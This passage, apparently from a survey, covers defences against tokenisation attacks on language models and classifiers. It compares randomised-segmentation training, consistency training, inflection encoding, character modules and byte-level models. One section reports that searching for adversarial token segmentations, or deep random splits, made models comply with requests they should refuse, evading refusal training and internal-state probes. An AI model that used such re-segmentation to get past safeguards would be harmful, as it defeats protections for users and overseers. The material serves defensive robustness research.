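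Uniform-k can produce more segmentations than StochasTok and samples them more evenly. Steger and colleagues tested these two differences separately by adding schemes that changed only one of them. Against the weakest version of the attack, all the schemes did about equally well. When the attack searched more widely or began from a random segmentation, the schemes with a larger range did better, but sampling the same range more evenly made no significant difference. A weak attack can therefore hide the benefit of training on a larger range of segmentations.

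The effect of varying the segmentation also depends on the stage of training. The small model's results on CUTE, in per cent, compare varying it in pre-training, in fine-tuning and in both.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Canonical segmentation | Adversarial segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62 | 7 |
| StochasTok | Canonical | 79 | 21 |
| Canonical | Uniform-k | 74 | 43 |
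| StochasTok | Uniform-k | 86 | 71 |

Pre-training on varied segmentations gave little protection when followed by ordinary fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tunes a classifier from a public model can therefore get much of the protection by varying the segmentations during fine-tuning.

Some protection is possible without training. Steger and colleagues gave a Llama 8B model five solved examples before each Language Game question. When the examples had canonical segmentation, the attack cut accuracy from 83.8 to 18.8 per cent. When StochasTok re-segmented the examples, accuracy was 89.2 per cent before the attack and 50.4 per cent after it. On general-knowledge benchmarks, where random segmentation did less harm, re-segmenting the examples gained only a few points.

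BPE-dropout also improved on ordinary fine-tuning for both Llama and Qwen, but it is harder to control. On one 15-word sentence, a dropout rate of 0.1 added 0.75 splits on average, and a rate of 0.5 added 22, with individual draws ranging from 6 to 44. It also produces some segmentations far more often than others. At a rate of 0.1, it leaves "juicy" in its canonical form 73 per cent of the time, so the model gets little training on other segmentations of the word. StochasTok-uni and Uniform-k did as well or better at comparable levels of splitting, though their settings do not convert exactly into dropout rates.

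A theorem in the same study sets a limit on how far a one-layer model's output can move when $k$ tokens change, and this limit grows with $\sqrt{k}$. The theorem applies to any set of weights, so it does not explain why varied training helps. Its proof also compares the two token lists position by position, but most re-segmentations add tokens and shift everything after them. A more informative result is that varied fine-tuning brought the models' internal vectors for different segmentations of the same word closer together, especially in the deeper layers, while ordinary fine-tuning did not.

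The evidence on edited strings is much weaker. Steger and colleagues tested the small pre-trained model on the question set from Altıntaş and colleagues, using canonical segmentation. Varied pre-training raised the number of correct answers on keyboard typos from 12 to 17 out of 41 (29.3 to 41.5 per cent), but lowered it on contractions from 24 to 17 out of 41 (58.5 to 41.5 per cent). Overall accuracy fell from 37.5 to 36.2 per cent.

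### Re-segmenting the prompt but not the answer

Varied pre-training also made the small model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity on canonical text from 29.8 to 53.1. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* gives a mathematical reason. A model trained on randomly split text has to predict the split as well as the words.

Let $q(t \mid x)$ be the probability that the random tokeniser cuts text $x$ into the tokens $t$, and let $P$ be the model's probabilities. The average loss on re-segmented text is then

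$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(T)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q(\cdot \mid X))] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid X))]$$

The first term is the loss for predicting the text. The second is the entropy of the split, a measure of its unpredictability, which training cannot reduce. The third measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible splits differ from the tokeniser's, and it is zero when they match.

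BPE-dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives "juicy" seven possible segmentations with an entropy of about 0.80 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Even a model that was certain the next word was "juicy" would have an average loss of 0.80 nats, whereas its loss could be zero with canonical segmentation. The model also minimises its training loss by imitating the random splits, so it learns to write non-canonical tokens.

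Re-segmenting only the prompt avoids this extra entropy. If $Z$ is the prompt's text and $X$ is the continuation, the lowest possible loss is $H(X \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the continuation given the prompt, exactly as in canonical training. This is because the tokeniser draws the split from the prompt's text alone, so the split neither adds nor removes information about the continuation. A model that reaches this minimum on canonical prompts can also reach it on re-segmented ones, provided it makes the same predictions for every segmentation. A classifier also avoids the extra entropy, because it outputs a label instead of text that could be split.

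The proof is about the best model that training could reach, and real fine-tuning can fall short of it. The retokenisation paper tested consistency training, in which a frozen copy of the model receives each prompt in canonical form, while the copy being trained receives the canonical form and eight random segmentations. The loss penalises differences between the two copies, either in their predicted next tokens or in their internal states. The target is the model's own behaviour on the canonical form, so the training needs no labels.

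The prompts mixed ordinary instructions with requests that a model should refuse. Each trained model was then tested with an attack that ran a new search for segmentations that would make it comply with 200 further requests it should refuse. The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B. Its last column is the percentage-point change in score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training | Attack success | Refusals of safe prompts | Maths accuracy |
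|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | |
| Consistency with canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −4.2 |
| StochasTok, prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% | −17.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, re-segmented prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −12.8 |
| Consistency, matching outputs | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.3 |
| Consistency, matching internal states | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers stopped the attack equally well but reduced accuracy more. Its high refusal rate may be partly due to chance, since two further runs gave rates of 9.2 and 11.0 per cent.

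Smaller models lost more capability for the same protection. Matching outputs cut attack success from 32.0 to 0.5 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5 to 9.5 per cent on Gemma-3-4B, but both models lost more than 20 points on a test of following instructions. Matching internal states reduced attack success on Gemma further, to 4.0 per cent, but lowered its score on the maths problems by 54 points.

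### Why shallow splits did not protect

The random segmentations in the successful runs had 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical prompts. When the retokenisation paper repeated the output-matching run with StochasTok's sampler, which made prompts only 1.28 times as long, attack success was 16.5 per cent, up from 2.0 per cent in the original run. A 15-token prompt would gain about 39 tokens at the first ratio and about four at the second.

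That comparison varied both the sampler and the depth. A second series used StochasTok throughout, on both prompts and answers, and varied only how much it split tokens.

| Length relative to canonical | Attack success | Non-canonical share of tokens the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 41.5% | 0.01% |
| 1.09 | 37.0% | 1.7% |
| 1.24 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 2.07 | 11.5% | 83.7% |
| 2.50 | 8.0% | 92.3% |
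| 3.31 | 4.5% | 42.2% |

Attack success fell steadily as the splits became deeper, so depth matters even with the same sampler. The last column shows the side effect expected from the entropy argument. The share stayed below 0.1 per cent with prompt-only training.

The likely reason is that deep splitting is harmful in itself. The untrained model gave unsafe answers in 22.8 per cent of attempts when requests were split at random, without any search, into segmentations with 21 to 40 extra tokens. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state recognised every request in a held-out set as one to refuse when the tokenisation was canonical. It recognised only 60 per cent when random splits were as deep as the attack's, and 32 per cent under the attack itself. Training on shallow splits gives the model almost no practice with inputs like these. After output matching on deep splits, the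 same classifier recognised 92 per cent of attacked requests without being refitted.

Choosing the hardest segmentations made no detectable difference here, unlike in the translation work. Consistency training normally uses the canonical prompt and the two of its eight random segmentations with the highest loss, but a run that used all of them equally did just as well. The two results do not conflict, because picking the worst two of eight is a much milder selection than the gradient search in the translation work.

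### Why more segmentations could not replace more prompts

The content of the training prompts also mattered. Output matching on ordinary instructions alone left attack success at 31.5 per cent, even though it removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between canonical and re-segmented versions of the requests the model should refuse. Making the representations of different segmentations more similar was therefore not enough, and the training data had to include the behaviour that needed protection. For a sentiment classifier, this suggests training on re-segmented reviews rather than general text.

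Extra segmentations take almost no effort to produce, unlike new prompts, so it would be useful if they could replace some of the prompts in a training set. The retokenisation paper tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by removing prompts and, in half the runs, adding enough segmentations of the remaining ones to keep the number of training samples the same. The figures are attack success rates after output matching.

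| Prompts kept | Same number of segmentations per prompt | Extra segmentations to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | |
| Half | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| A quarter | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| An eighth | 6.0% | 20.6% |

The extra segmentations did not make up for the missing prompts, and with an eighth of the prompts they made the results worse. Maths accuracy also fell further, by 25.9 points with the extra segmentations and 15.9 without them. Segmenting an old prompt in another way gives the model more practice at treating different segmentations alike, but adds no new text to generalise from.

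When the model was trained to match internal states, both at the end of the prompt and throughout the answer, the number of prompts made little difference. Attack success stayed between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent in every run. One untested explanation is that output matching concentrates its changes in the parts of the internal state that determine the next word, which other tasks also use, while state matching spreads its changes more widely. Each setting had only one training run on one model, so the finding needs repeating.

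### Whether the protection extends to edited text

Consistency training also gave the models some protection against misspellings, although the training data contained none. Eight random letter substitutions raised the untrained OLMo model's rate of unsafe answers from 0 to 19.5 per cent. With the same substitutions, the rate stayed at 0 after output matching and was 1.0 per cent after state matching. Training on ordinary instructions alone made the model less safe, with a rate of 26.5 per cent.

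The training protected one behaviour but did not make the models better at handling typos in general. On harmless prompts, misspellings changed the answers of trained and untrained models by the same amount. A classifier trained this way might likewise keep some labels stable under typos without interpreting the misspelt words any more accurately.

Edits chosen by an attacker were also harder to resist than random ones. Output matching cut the success rate of Charmer, the character-editing attack, from 48.0 to 17.0 per cent on Llama but only from 50.0 to 41.6 per cent on OLMo. The success rate of an attack that appends text to the prompt rose on OLMo from 65.5 to 81.6 per cent. Consistency training therefore defends strongly against altered segmentation of unchanged text but unreliably against edited strings.

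### Changing what the model receives

The other approach is to change the model's input so that a small edit has a small effect. Base-inflection encoding, from Tan and colleagues, does this for changes to a word's inflection. Before the ordinary tokeniser runs, a program replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form and a symbol for its grammatical form. "Took" becomes "take" plus a past-tense symbol, and "taking" becomes "take" plus a different symbol. An attacker who changes the inflection therefore changes only the symbol.

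Tan and colleagues ran their inflection attack separately against BERT with and without the encoding. On the sentence-comparison task, the encoding raised accuracy under attack from 58.7 to 76.1 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 83.4 to 83.0. Replacing all the grammatical symbols with one dummy symbol raised accuracy under attack to 80.2 per cent and lowered clean accuracy to 82.3. Most of the protection therefore comes from the constant base form. Translation depends more on grammar, and the dummy symbol lowered its score on clean text by 1.5 BLEU points.

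They also compared the encoding with an extra round of training on attacked examples. On text from the same sources as the training data, training on attacked examples gave 83.9 per cent under attack, against 81.1 for the encoding after an equal extra round. On text from other sources, it fell to 75.8, while the encoding stayed at 81.0.

The encoding depends on software that labels each word's part of speech, and that software makes mistakes. In "it could turns out even better", the software labelled "turns" as an uninflected noun, so the encoding left the word unchanged. Misspellings also cause such mistakes. The method helps with edited strings only when the edit is an inflection, and it does nothing against an attacker who submits token IDs directly, because those bypass the text stage.

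*Char2Subword* (Aguilar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) deals with misspellings more generally, using a module that turns a word's letters into a single vector. The module learns to imitate the embedding table of multilingual BERT, and its training includes words with one letter mistyped, repeated, swapped, dropped or changed in case. In the best-performing version, words in the vocabulary keep their ordinary embeddings, and the module supplies a vector for any other word instead of letting the tokeniser split it. For example, BERT's tokeniser cuts "BUSINESS" into B, US, INE and SS, but the module gives it a vector whose nearest neighbour is "Business".

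Aguilar and colleagues tested the module with DeepWordBug, the black-box misspelling attack, on the sentiment of tweets that mix Spanish and English.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | After attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 56.10 | 39.32 | 16.78 |
| With the letter-reading module | 57.71 | 45.30 | 12.41 |

The module helps against edited strings, reducing the loss of accuracy by about a quarter, but the attack still removed more than a fifth of the model's accuracy. Tolerating typos can also make the module miss real differences between words. Some of its errors in telling Spanish from English came from words that are spelt almost alike in both, where a single letter can decide the language. If the system accepts only text, an attacker can't change the segmentation of a word that the module reads whole, because the word has no subword pieces to rearrange.

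Byte-level models remove subwords altogether. If the vocabulary contains only single bytes and a few special markers, each string has exactly one token sequence, so even an attacker with token access cannot re-segment an unchanged text. Deleting a letter from "juicy" removes one token and leaves the other four intact, although the word needs five tokens instead of two. But the edit still changes the word. The byte-level model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained lost as much accuracy on noisy English text as the one with GPT-2's tokeniser. The noise consisted of realistic errors rather than edits chosen by an attacker, so the test does not show how a byte-level model would fare against a search for the most damaging edit.
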